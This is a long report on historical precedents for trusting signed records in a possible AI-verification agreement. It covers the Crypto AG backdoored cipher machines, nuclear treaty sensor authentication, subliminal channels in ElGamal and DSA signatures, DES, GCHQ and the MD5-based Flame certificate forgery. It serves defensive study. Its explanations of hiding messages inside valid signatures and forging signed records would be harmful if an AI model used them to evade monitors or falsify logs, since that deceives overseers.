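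Dissatisfied customers had few independent suppliers to turn to. The main one was another Swiss company, Gretag, whose encryption the NSA mostly could not break. The services tried to buy Gretag and ran smear campaigns to keep customers away.

The clearest public warning to Crypto AG's customers came on 14 April 1986, when US President Ronald Reagan justified air strikes on Libya, one of those customers, by describing messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin about the bombing of a West Berlin discotheque. The Washington Post reported the next day that the United States had intercepted and decoded Libyan cables. Iranian officials questioned Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, about the machines, but Iran kept using them, and the NSA's 19,000 decrypts date from two years later.

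Iran arrested Bühler in March 1992 and held him for nine months. Dobson and colleagues link the arrest to suspicion of the machines. Crypto Museum reports that the charges included spying and bribery but nothing about rigged equipment. It also reports that the CIA thought Iran wanted to trade him for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested. The charges fit a planned trade better than suspicion of the machines, though Iran could have had both motives. The BND secretly paid his bail of $1 million. Bühler, who had not known who really owned the company, returned in January 1993. The company dismissed him two months later, and he told the press that it had given German and American intelligence a way into its machines.

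The affair frightened the BND, which was also short of money and uneasy about spying on its European partners. In December 1993 it agreed to leave, and on 30 June 1994 it handed its shares to the CIA, so some accounts date its exit to 1993 and others to 1994.

In December 1995 The Baltimore Sun published stronger evidence from the minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola, the American electronics company developing the HC-500's encryption. The minutes listed an NSA cryptologist alongside Crypto AG staff. Crypto AG's chief executive called the allegations "pure invention", and the company stayed in business for another two decades. Changes in the market contributed more to its decline than the allegations did. Public research made weak algorithms harder to disguise, and cheap software let governments do without special machines. Some governments began to make their own equipment, including Iraq's,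 because Saddam Hussein insisted on it.

In 2018 Crypto AG was broken up among new owners, and its legal shell went into liquidation the following year. Swissinfo observed that after the operation was exposed in 2020, the states that the services had spied on stayed particularly quiet, because any comment would have admitted their own negligence. A government that discovered it had accepted forged chip logs might keep quiet for the same reason.

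### The customers it never had

Neither the Soviet Union nor China was a customer. The Soviet Union had changed all its cipher systems in 1948, and the Americans could no longer read them. The services therefore got the most intelligence from countries that could not easily build or test cipher machines themselves. This suggests that a rival with expert codemakers would also refuse foreign verification equipment.

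The inference has limits, because the West also restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Dobson notes that in 1957 West Germany let Siemens sell a related cipher technology to every country except the Soviet Union and its affiliates. The bloc was also interested in Crypto AG's machines. GPDel found that Warsaw Pact intelligence services tried to obtain them through third parties in 1988, perhaps to learn how to read other customers' messages.

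A state that needs a cipher machine can build its own. Under an AI agreement, the two sides would have to accept the same measurements, so at least one would have to trust equipment that it did not make alone. It might do so if its experts could take sample units apart, but a Swiss test of a Crypto AG machine shows that even this may not establish whether the equipment can be trusted.

### What Swiss intelligence knew

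In 1977 the company's former head of development told the Swiss federal police that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and were weakening the machines it exported. According to GPDel, the army's signals office did not obtain a suitable machine until 1982, when it got one from a neighbouring state. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out manipulation. It had found that the machine's circuits did not match the user documentation, which was suspicious but could have been an error.

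The police investigated again in 1994, after Bühler's accusations. They questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two could describe any manipulation. They traced the owners only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital.

The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company was exporting weak machines. When the police investigated, the service replied that it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind the company. It was collecting technical details so that it could read messages encrypted on the weak machines itself, and later it did so with American consent.

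GPDel found that only the head of the intelligence service and one or two colleagues knew of the arrangement at any one time, and that they did not tell their ministers. This is narrower than Crypto Museum's claim that the Swiss government knew from at least 1993. The Local (2020) quotes a statement from the parliament that the government learned of the arrangement only in late 2019. According to the CIA history, a company director told the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger, about it in the 1990s. Villiger told GPDel that he remembered no such briefing, and the committee could not establish whether it took place.

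GPDel concluded that the collaboration with the Americans was legal but made the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what Crypto AG did. It also warned that foreign intelligence services have an interest in using Swiss companies as cover because other states trust Switzerland's neutrality. As of 2020, Swiss law still allowed a foreign service to use such a company against other states if it did so jointly with Swiss intelligence.

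Parties to an AI agreement might want a company in a neutral country to make their chips' signing hardware or the meters in their data centres. They would need to know who owned the company, and the Swiss police failed to find out who owned Crypto AG, which was based in Switzerland. The parties could not count on the neutral government to warn them, since its intelligence service might be sharing the benefits of the secret ownership without telling ministers.

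GPDel believes that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, and says it was important that the authorities could test the machines or influence their design. It adds that this is possible only with suppliers that develop and manufacture in Switzerland, and that buying encryption from foreign suppliers would be irresponsible. Each party to an AI agreement could apply the same reasoning to any equipment it did not make, which is one argument for each party building its own verification equipment.

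## Nuclear treaty sensors from the 1970s: authenticating evidence between rivals

From about 1970, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on monitoring equipment that two hostile states could both trust. A typical station sat unattended in one country, recorded ground vibrations and sent the data to the other country, which used it to check for underground nuclear tests. Gustavus Simmons, a Sandia mathematician, published much of the cryptography. These stations are the closest precedent for signed chip logs, because in both cases the equipment sits on the territory of the state that has a reason to falsify its data.

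Unattended stations reduced the need for foreign inspectors, whose numbers Washington and Moscow had failed to agree on in 1963. But the Soviet Union also distrusted monitoring itself. According to Allan Krass's 1985 study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the United States saw promises to disarm as empty gestures without adequate control, while the Soviet Union considered verifying military activities without disarmament close to espionage.

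Simmons uses "host" for the state where the station stands and "monitor" for the state that receives the data. The host is therefore the prover and the monitor is the verifier.

### Data that the host can read

Suppose the United States has a seismic station in the Soviet Union. If the station sends its data unprotected, the Soviets can replace the record of an explosion with a quiet one. The United States could prevent this by encrypting the data with a key kept secret from the Soviets. But then the Soviets could not check whether the station was also sending intercepted radio messages, so they would have good reason to refuse the encryption.

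Sandia's solution was authentication without secrecy, which lets the host read the messages but not change them undetected. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of a 48-bit reading followed by 16 zeros. The station encrypts all 64 bits together, so changing any part of the encrypted message scrambles the whole message when it is decrypted. The monitor decrypts each message and accepts it only if it ends in the 16 zeros. Only 2^48 of the 2^64 possible encrypted messages pass this test, so a host that sends one at random has a 1 in 2^16, or 1 in 65,536, chance of deceiving the monitor.

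The host also needs a key to read the messages. In an ordinary cipher, the same key encrypts and decrypts, so a host that had it in advance could encrypt a false reading. The monitor therefore can't hand over the key until each message has been sent, and the station must use a new key for the next one. The host then discovers any smuggled information too late to stop it, which Simmons thought could be an unacceptable risk if the message was long.

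Public-key cryptography removes the delay. The station encrypts each message with a private key. The host has the public key in advance, so it can check each message before forwarding it but cannot forge one.

Sandia also used simpler methods in surveillance equipment. *Data Transmission Authentication Techniques for Use in Unattended Surveillance Systems* (Johnson, 1989) describes memory chips filled with random authentication numbers. Here too, the designers preferred authentication to encryption, so that the data could be sent unencrypted for anyone to verify.

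### When the verifier can forge

A shared secret key protects the monitor from forgery by the host, but it also lets the monitor forge records. Suppose the United States announces that its station has recorded a Soviet test, and publishes the authenticated record. The Soviet Union replies that the Americans invented the record and authenticated it with their own copy of the key. A third state cannot settle the dispute by examining the record, because the monitor could have produced exactly the same record as the station.

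A public-key signature would let the third state settle the dispute, but only if no copy of the private key exists outside the station. The Americans may have kept one if they built the station, and the Soviets may have kept one if they generated the key.

In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) proposes chaining two or more authentication channels, so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. For example, an American unit inside the station could sign each reading and a Soviet unit could sign the result. Neither country could then forge a record alone, or disown an old one by publishing its key, since the other signature would still count. Simmons claims that an undetectable forgery would require all the parties to act together, that no data need stay secret from anyone, and that the system can convince an arbiter.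 After nearly two decades of work, he considered this a complete technical solution.

The solution protects only against manipulation of the data, such as forgery, alteration and the resending of old records. Simmons assumed that a suitable data acquisition system already existed. His guarantee also fails if both units use the same signature scheme and the host has secretly broken it, because the host can then work out both private keys and sign a false record with both. The chain would stop such a host only if at least one unit used a scheme that the host could not break.

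### A hidden message in a valid signature

In 1978 the United States was considering a way to show the Soviet Union how many Minuteman nuclear missiles it had in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) explains that the Soviet Union would have needed signed messages that it could verify and the United States could not forge. Simmons discovered that such signatures could carry a second message that nobody else could detect, and he called this a subliminal channel.

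ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), by the cryptography writer Klaus Schmeh, retells Simmons's account in more detail. Trucks would have moved 100 missiles and many dummy loads among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike could not target the missiles. Each silo would have had a sealed unit with sensors, a transmitter and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. The Soviets would have queried every unit and counted the answers that reported a missile. The experts had already approved the scheme when it reached Sandia for help with the hardware. Simmons saw that the Soviet module could hide information about the missiles' locations in its answers. Ten bits are enough to identify one of the 1,000 silos, because 2^10 is 1,024.

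The NSA accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the scheme, and Simmons attributed this to its cost. Some of the background is uncertain because Simmons was writing about 20 years later, partly from notes he no longer understood. A reader of the blog objected that the SALT II arms treaty, which supposedly prompted the scheme, required no reduction in Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have confused Minuteman with the later MX missile. His 1985 paper does confirm that the idea began as a way to cheat in treaty verification, though it doesn't mention Minuteman.

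In the simplest version, the station has two private keys instead of one. It encrypts the reading with the first key to send a hidden 0 and with the second to send a hidden 1. The host's key decrypts both kinds of message correctly, so the host sees only the agreed reading. The receiver knows both private keys, so it can encrypt the reading with each and see which result matches the message it received.

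Some signature schemes provide this choice without any extra keys, because they allow many valid signatures on the same message. One is the scheme that Taher ElGamal proposed in the 1980s. In a miniature version, the public numbers are the prime 11 and the base 2. The private key is 8, and the public key is 3, because 2^8 leaves 3 on division by 11. To sign the reading 5, the station does the following:

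1. It picks a number *r* that shares no factor with 10, which means 1, 3, 7 or 9.
2. It computes *x*, the remainder of 2^*r* on division by 11.
3. It finds a *y* for which 8*x* + *ry* leaves 5 on division by 10.

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). A verifier accepts it if 3^*x* × *x*^*y* leaves the same remainder on division by 11 as 2^5, which is 10. All four choices of *r* pass:

| Hidden bits | *r* | Signature (*x*, *y*) | Remainder in the check |
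|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | (2, 9) | 10 |
| 01 | 3 | (8, 7) | 10 |
| 10 | 7 | (7, 7) | 10 |
| 11 | 9 | (6, 3) | 10 |

An honest station picks *r* at random, while a rigged one picks the *r* that stands for the bits it wants to send. Suppose it sends (7, 7). The receiver knows the private key, so it can compute 5 − 8 × 7 = −51, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 10. It then looks for an *r* such that 7*r* leaves the same remainder. The answer is 7, which stands for the bits 10. With numbers this small, the host could compile the same table. With a prime of several hundred digits, it would have to solve a problem that nobody is known to be able to solve.

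In this version, the receiver needs the private key to read the hidden bits, so it can also forge signatures. In the missile scheme, the Soviets would have built the module and could have kept its key anyway. Simmons (1994), in *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA*, acknowledged several shortcomings in his ElGamal channel. He then turned to the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), the method in the new US Digital Signature Standard. May (1993), in *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, brought a preprint by Simmons to a cryptography mailing list. In it, Simmons called the DSA the most hospitable setting for hidden messages yet found. By 1998 he put the potential capacity at a couple of hundred bits per signature, up from a couple of bits at the start.

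A hidden channel can also make forgery possible. Cryptographers later showed that a rigged device could leak its own DSA private key in two consecutive signatures. A state that accepted foreign signing hardware for its AI chips would have to worry that the signatures were carrying hidden information abroad, even if it could read every log. Plain RSA, which allows only one valid signature for each hash, avoids this problem.

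### Signing data for the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but according to the European Leadership Network's *The CTBT a success story and keystone for reinforcing the NPT regime*, 187 countries have signed it and 178 have ratified it. Most of the 337 facilities planned for its International Monitoring System are already sending data. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and some sample the air for radioactive material.

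Sandia had prepared for such a network. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) describes a signing module, based on the Digital Signature Standard, for treaties between two or more states. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommends public-key signatures at all critical stations. If the many members of a network shared a key instead, any state that could check a record could also forge one.

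Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes how such a system worked in practice. It doesn't name the organisation, but its description of a worldwide network that monitors the air, the oceans and the ground for mutually distrusting states fits the test-ban network. The project began in early 1999. Several governments preferred DSA to RSA because they did not want to spread encryption technology, and DSA keys could in principle be used only to sign data and check signatures. They therefore chose a signature scheme from the family that Simmons had found so well suited to hidden messages. A station that signed a frame of data every ten seconds and hid 160 bits in each signature could send out about 170 kilobytes of hidden data a day.

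The designers also considered threshold cryptography, which splits a private key among several parties so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign. They rejected it partly because no practical version existed for the DSA. Researchers had also found that in some threshold systems a small group could forge a signature or one participant could discover the whole key. Under the procedure the designers chose instead, a team at the station generates the keys and sends the public key to a management centre in a signed message. A minimum number of officers must then approve it before the certificate authority, which vouches for the stations' keys, issues a certificate.

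This rule makes it hard for a few dishonest officers to certify a false key. But the authority puts only one DSA signature on each certificate, however many people approve it, so anyone who broke the authority's key could certify a false key without anyone's approval.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes a later version of the arrangement. Each station has a security token that generates a key pair and holds the private key. The public key goes to the certificate authority through a portal run by the treaty organisation's secretariat. The station signs each frame of data using the elliptic-curve version of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA). The International Data Centre in Vienna and the member states' own data centres check the signatures. If a signature fails, the Vienna centre doesn't use that data to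 detect explosions.

The secretariat also needs to sign its commands to stations. These commands can start a calibration or manage keys. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) reports a trial in which engineers changed a station's key pair remotely. Someone who could forge commands might therefore interfere with a station without forging any of its data.

Station operators still play a large part in managing the keys. *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, from the treaty organisation (CTBTO), announced a course in April 2026 to teach operators nominated by member states how to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them. If an operator is loyal to the host, the system depends on the token to keep the private key from being copied. Simmons's chain would have given a second party its own key in the same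 station.

### What would expose a false record

Sandia's 2014 presentation lists geophysical analysis as a second, separate test of authenticity. Analysts watch each station's background noise for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. If a host tested a bomb and sent a forged quiet record from its own station, stations abroad could still detect the seismic waves. A forged record of an explosion could be checked the same way, because nearby stations should have recorded a real explosion too.

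A host that had secretly broken the signature scheme could sign false data for foreign stations too, but it would have to intercept their real data and replace it. The originals might still survive at the stations, which *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) advised to keep their data for a short time. An operator abroad could compare that copy with the data received in Vienna. The forger would also have to make the different kinds of measurement agree. *Putting the CTBT into practice* notes that seismometers on land can pick up sounds from the sea, and that underwater sensors can add information about some events inland. Radioactive gas may drift across a border days later. These checks work best for large explosions, since a small one may register clearly at only a few stations.

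Physical seals protect the equipment against tampering. The 2014 arrangement puts it in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that reports any intrusion. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes newer treaty sensors that destroy their private key if someone tampers with the enclosure. These sensors also number their messages, so a host cannot resend an old one unnoticed. None of these measures would stop a host that had worked out the key mathematically.

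AI verification would have fewer independent measurements. A host country can't stop an explosion's signals from reaching other countries, but a training run produces no comparable signals. Its heat and electricity use are easiest to measure inside the host's territory, where the host can interfere.

### Whether either side feared a secret break

The published work mostly assumes that the cryptography is sound. Simmons's limit on the host's chance of forging a message applies only if the cipher is "adequately secure", and his 1985 paper doesn't cover the case where one side secretly knows that it isn't. Crawford and Chadwick consider false signatures at one station or a minority of stations, and expect the other stations and other types of sensor to reveal them. This safeguard would still help if one side broke the signature scheme that all the stations share, but only because the physical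 measurements would have to agree with each other.

According to *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats* (1996), the test-ban monitoring regime had not clearly stated which threats it wanted to address. In the security review from the same year, the parties still had to agree on whom and what the system should trust. These statements leave open whether any government privately worried about a secret code break.

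Some evidence suggests that the two sides were reluctant to rely on each other's cryptography. In the missile scheme, the Soviet Union would have built its own module, which would have protected it against an American backdoor. One reader of Schmeh's blog, who had skimmed Simmons's history, thought the Americans had let the Soviets choose the algorithm because the Americans hoped to learn about Soviet research. This motive is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Simmons also worked on authentication codes whose security does not depend on an opponent's computing power, although this doesn't show that he expected anyone to break other codes.

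*Seismic Data Authenticator* (1997), a mailing-list notice, reports that a 1992 Sandia document by the engineer Bill Payne cited deficient algorithms that the NSA had supplied for a treaty monitoring device. In *Other Hagengruber fun with taxpayers’ money* (1998), the device's builder says he wasted about $50,000 a week on the project because of a flawed concept and a deficient algorithm. This is one engineer's allegation, and it does not show that the NSA planted a weakness or that the Soviet Union suspected one. An algorithm can also be deficient because it is slow or badly suited to the equipment.

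McCurley's *A fast portable implementation of the Secure Hash Algorithm, III* reports that an NSA scientist discovered a weakness in the Secure Hash Algorithm, a public standard that NIST had proposed in 1992, and that a slightly changed version replaced it. In that case the government announced the discovery.

Almost all of this record comes from American laboratories, so it reveals little about what Soviet experts feared. But it shows how suddenly a signature scheme could fail. In 1984 Simmons presented a second subliminal channel, in a new signature scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir, and considered it the most attractive practical version. Within a week of his talk, the mathematician John Pollard had broken the scheme. Pollard told Simmons privately, and Simmons added the news to his published paper. A mathematician working for one of the rival governments would have had reason to keep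 such a break secret.

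## From DES in 1974 to the Flame certificate in 2012: how far secret cryptanalysis ran ahead

Government cryptographers and their contractors have kept important discoveries secret, and a few later disclosures show how many years they were ahead of public research. The longest well-documented lead is about 16 years, and in that case they used the secret to strengthen a public standard. Flame, espionage software that researchers found in 2012, is more worrying. It carried a forged Microsoft certificate, which makes it the closest known precedent for a state passing off false signed records as genuine.

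### What IBM knew about DES

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's cipher became a US national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Nobody explained the contents of eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, on which the cipher's strength depended. The NSA had advised IBM, and many people suspected that the tables hid a weakness.

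Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the tables, explained IBM's secrecy in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that the IBM team knew by 1974 of a powerful method for attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and that publishing the design criteria would have revealed it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept both secret so that the United States would not lose its advantage over other countries.

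DES enciphers a message block in 16 rounds. Each round combines the message with bits of the secret key and passes the result through the S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. A key bit of 1 flips the message bit it is combined with, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. If an attacker enciphers two messages with a chosen difference between them, the key therefore changes both in the same way and leaves the difference intact. Only the S-boxes alter the difference unpredictably, and they make some output differences more likely than others. When two inputs to the first S-box differ by 110100, for example, the outputs differ by 0010 in eight of the 32 possible pairs, whereas an even spread would give two. The attacker follows the likeliest differences from round to round and enciphers pairs of messages until one pair fits the whole pattern, which reveals bits of the key.

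IBM chose the tables to make such patterns rare. For any input difference, no output difference could occur in more than eight of the 32 pairs, and other rules forced differences to spread to more S-boxes. The best pattern left to an attacker affects three S-boxes in every second round. The difference has to cancel out in all three, which happens with this probability:

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 ≈ 1/234

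The pattern has to survive six such rounds, and 234^6 is about 1.6 × 10^14. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who rediscovered the method in public, estimated that their attack on DES would need about that many chosen messages. The machine with the secret key would have to encipher all of them, more than 10^15 bytes, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. The tables protected DES against an attack that the public did not yet know, though not against someone trying all 2^56 keys.

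Biham and Shamir had been working on the method since 1988, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on another cipher, and Biham and Shamir published their own papers soon after. IBM was therefore about 16 years ahead. The NSA's lead would be longer if it knew of the method before IBM did.

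Coppersmith was defending his own work, but anyone can check his main claim by computing how well the published tables resist the attack. Researchers had already worked out several of the criteria from the tables. Before 1990, however, users could not tell whether the NSA's advice had helped or harmed them. A government that had planted a weakness would have been just as reluctant to explain the tables.

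The designers' secret knowledge also had limits. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, in which the attacker looks for sums of input and output bits that agree more often than chance. It needs less text than the differential attack, and the attacker does not have to choose the text. IBM had tested single output bits for this weakness but, as far as Coppersmith could remember, had not tested combinations of them.

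### Public-key cryptography in secret

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had a shorter lead but kept its secret for longer. In the 1960s, James Ellis, one of its cryptographers, wondered whether two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. He describes his answer in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, which GCHQ released in December 1997. A wartime Bell Telephone report had suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line and then subtract it, so an eavesdropper would hear only noise. Ellis realised that no shared key was needed if the recipient took part in the encryption. In January 1970 he proved that this could also work for enciphered text, although his proof relied on impossibly large tables.

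Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. It was a special case of RSA in which the public exponent equals the modulus, so in the earlier small example with *n* = 3233, *e* would also be 3233. Public researchers first described RSA in April 1977, about three and a half years later. Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found the method of agreeing on a key that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976.

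In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) reports that experts accepted GCHQ's claims but argues that the agency did not understand what it had found. In his view, digital signatures did not occur to GCHQ because armed forces already had a chain of command for distributing keys and had little need to deal with strangers. Ellis's account is consistent with this. He limited himself to techniques that were already public, but he did not claim signatures, which had been public for two decades by 1997. He also acknowledges that GCHQ had not anticipated public-key schemes based on the knapsack problem. Public researchers therefore seem to have come up with digital signatures first, and signatures are the use of cryptography that matters most for verification.

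### How a collision moves a signature

Ron Rivest designed the hash function MD5 in 1991, and it became the usual hash function to use with RSA for signing certificates on the internet. MD5 processes a message in 512-bit blocks, updating a 128-bit state after each one. The final state is the hash.

In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented the first MD5 collisions. *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5*, by Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues, explains that the two messages in each pair had to be identical except for 128 consecutive random-looking bytes. This made it hard to create two documents with usefully different meanings, and nobody presented a convincing threat. Two years later Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger removed the restriction with the chosen-prefix collision. The attacker chooses two different beginnings and computes some extra bytes for each, so that both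 bring MD5 to the same internal state. If the two messages are identical from that point on, their hashes will be too.

A toy hash function shows how this works. The state starts at 0. For each number in the message, the function adds the number to the state, squares the sum, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101 as the new state.

| Part of the certificate | Innocent version | State after it | Malicious version | State after it |
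|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen beginning | 12 | 43 | 47 | 88 |
| Collision bytes | 50 | 64 | 5 | 64 |
| Shared ending | 30 | 49 | 30 | 49 |

An authority that receives the innocent version signs its hash, 49, and the attacker copies the signature to the malicious version. The signature is genuine, and the authority's private key stays secret.

The numbers that produce a collision here are easy to find, because 43 + 50 and 88 + 5 both make 93. An attack on MD5 takes two stages. The first is a birthday search, in which a computer tries many short additions to both messages until the two states differ only in ways the attacker knows how to remove. The attacker then adds pairs of specially computed blocks, one to each message, and each pair removes some of the remaining differences until none are left.

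In December 2008 Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues used this method to create a false certificate authority that all common browsers trusted (*MD5 considered harmful today*, 2008). It would have let them certify their own key as belonging to any website. About 9,000 of the 30,000 certificates they had collected carried MD5 signatures, and one company, RapidSSL, had issued 97 percent of those, according to a mailing-list summary with the same title. The team bought an ordinary certificate from RapidSSL and moved its signature to the false one. The birthday search took 18 hours on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, and the second stage took three to ten hours on one PC. The researchers then worked with certificate authorities to end the use of MD5 signatures.

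### The Flame certificate

Microsoft had been replacing MD5 since at least 2008, but it overlooked a licensing service for Terminal Server, a Windows product for working on a remote computer. Sotirov's *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* (2012) explains that when a customer activated a licence server, Microsoft's system automatically issued a certificate with an MD5 signature, and nothing in the certificate prevented its use for signing software. On Windows XP, any such customer could therefore sign a program as Microsoft without breaking any cryptography. Windows 7 rejected these certificates because they contained a licensing extension that it could not process. Accounts differ on whether Vista rejected them too. To attack every version of Windows, Flame's makers needed a collision so that they could remove the extension while keeping Microsoft's signature.

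The forgery took six steps:

1. The attackers predicted the licensing certificate that Microsoft would issue, including the serial number and dates that Microsoft's system would fill in.
2. They wrote the beginning of a second certificate with the name "MS" and a public key whose private key they held.
3. They computed collision bytes for both certificates. In the malicious one, the bytes went into a field that Windows ignores. They made this field long enough to include the unwanted extension, so Windows ignored that as well.
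4. They requested the licensing certificate at the predicted moment, and Microsoft's system signed it.
5. They copied the signature to the malicious certificate, which had the same MD5 hash.
6. They signed their program with the private key from the second step.

The 2008 demonstration disguised the collision bytes in the innocent certificate as part of its public key, which looks random anyway. Flame's makers probably did the same, but their innocent certificate has never been found.

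The first step was the hardest. The serial number included the number of milliseconds since Microsoft's system had last started and a count of the certificates issued. The attackers could learn both by requesting certificates, but their final request had to arrive in the right millisecond, whereas the 2008 team only had to hit the right second. Each miss wasted a collision that had taken a lot of computing, and Sotirov estimated that the whole operation cost 10 to 100 times as much as the one against RapidSSL.

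Once Flame was on one computer, it could pose as the route to Windows Update for other computers on the local network and offer them its signed program as a security patch. It collected documents and recorded keystrokes, Skype conversations and microphone sound, mostly in the Middle East, especially Iran. Analysts were almost certain that a state had made it. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, cite a Washington Post report that Flame was a joint American and Israeli operation. The newspaper relied on unnamed officials and experts, so the attribution is plausible but unconfirmed.

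The malicious certificate was valid from 19 February 2010, more than five years after the first public MD5 collisions and 14 months after the demonstration against RapidSSL, so its makers could have learned from public research that MD5 signatures were unsafe. They needed an organisation that still issued these signatures and software that still accepted them. Software makers had a reason to keep accepting MD5, since many legitimate old signatures relied on it. But Stevens's *Counter-cryptanalysis* points out that a verifier cannot tell an old signature from a new one forged to look old. Parties to an AI agreement would have the same difficulty with old signed logs after retiring a signature scheme.

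### How the forgery came to light

Windows accepted the forged signature as valid. Iran's computer emergency team and two security laboratories, Kaspersky Lab and CrySyS Lab, discovered Flame in May 2012, when it had been active for at least two years and perhaps five. Nobody had a reason to examine its certificate before then, and the forgery would probably have gone unnoticed if the malware had not been found.

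Stevens then tested the certificate with a program he had written in 2008, which can detect a collision from only one of the two colliding messages. Known attacks on MD5 use a small set of differences between the two messages, so the program tries each difference, reconstructs the missing message's block, and checks whether both computations reach the same state. An ordinary message has a negligible chance of passing this check. The program found four collision blocks in Flame's certificate in 0.03 seconds.

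A verifier could run such a test on every record it receives, without waiting for a lucky discovery. But the test depends on a list of known differences, and Stevens does not guarantee that the list is complete. Flame's makers had reused differences that Wang's team had published. A state with a new attack might use differences that are not on the list, and its forgery would then pass.

The rest of Flame's method was new. Stevens at first assumed that Flame's makers had used his own attack, public since June 2009, but he found an unknown variant, according to CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked. He said at the time that designing it had taken "world-class cryptanalysis". He and Max Fillinger later reconstructed much of the method from the single certificate and estimated how much computation it took. These estimates are given in MD5 updates, where one update is the work of processing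 one block.

| Method of making two chosen certificates collide | Estimated MD5 updates |
|---|---|
| General search that uses no weakness in MD5 | 2^64.85 |
| Flame's method, closest fit to the evidence | 2^49.3 |
| Flame's method, lowest possible cost | 2^46.6 |
| Public method of 2009, with the same number of collision blocks | 2^44.55 |

The closest fit comes to about 40,000 hours on one processor core. To produce a collision in three days, the makers would have needed about 560 cores, which Fillinger and Stevens consider within reach of an academic group. If the makers had needed 100 attempts (an illustrative number) to hit the right millisecond, the same cores would have had to run for about ten months. The general search would have taken nearly 50,000 times as much computation per collision. An anonymous reviewer of the paper reasoned that anyone able to run that search in a reasonable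 time would not have bothered to develop a new method, which suggests a limit on the makers' computing power.

The public method needed about 27 times fewer updates than Flame's, by the closest fit. The difference may have been smaller in practice, because Flame's method is well suited to graphics processors. Even so, Fillinger and Stevens found "no indications at all of superior techniques". This later judgement deserves more weight than the remark about world-class cryptanalysis, because it follows a much fuller reconstruction.

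Flame's makers may have had better methods that they chose not to use. Matt Blaze, a cryptography researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote on Twitter that he would expect intelligence agencies to be very reluctant to expose a new technique in malware, Network Computing reported. Fillinger and Stevens doubt that this explains Flame. No one had publicly announced a way to detect a collision from a single certificate, so the makers had little apparent reason to hold back. If they had worried about exposure, they could have used the free public software available from 2009. Stevens suspects they had started work on their own method before that software appeared. This seems the simplest explanation, but it does not show what other teams in the same government could do.

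### Whether the gap has closed

The documented cases differ both in the length of the lead and in how long outsiders had to wait to learn of it.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Known in public | Secret work disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | 1994 |
| The idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | 1976 | December 1997 |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | December 1997 |
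| A practical way to forge certificates with MD5 | By about February 2010 | December 2008 | June 2012 |

These dates suggest that open research has caught up. In the last row, public researchers were ahead, and their method also needed less computation. By then cryptography had become a large academic field, and researchers around the world had spent years attacking MD5. A state that hoped to keep a break to itself in 2010 had many more competitors than IBM had in 1974.

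The problem with this argument is that outsiders learn of a secret lead only when its holder reveals it or makes a mistake. Ellis writes that agencies normally release such secrets only once "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". A break that still works is therefore the least likely to appear in the table. The DES and GCHQ secrets came out 20 to 28 years after the discoveries. With the same delay, a discovery an agency made in 2010 would become public between 2030 and 2038. The last row also doesn't show when governments first found MD5 collisions, since an agency could have had them before 2004 and never used them where anyone would notice.

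Open research has shortened some secret leads, because publishing a break ends the lead of anyone who already knew of it. But the cases don't establish an upper limit on the leads that remain. If a verifier changed its signature scheme only after a public break, a rival with a lead as long as IBM's could forge records for 16 years before the change began. Microsoft's software still accepted MD5 signatures eight years after the first public collisions, and a verifier that reacted as slowly would give the forger another eight years.

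## Dual_EC_DRBG, 2004 to 2015: a backdoored standard that someone else took over

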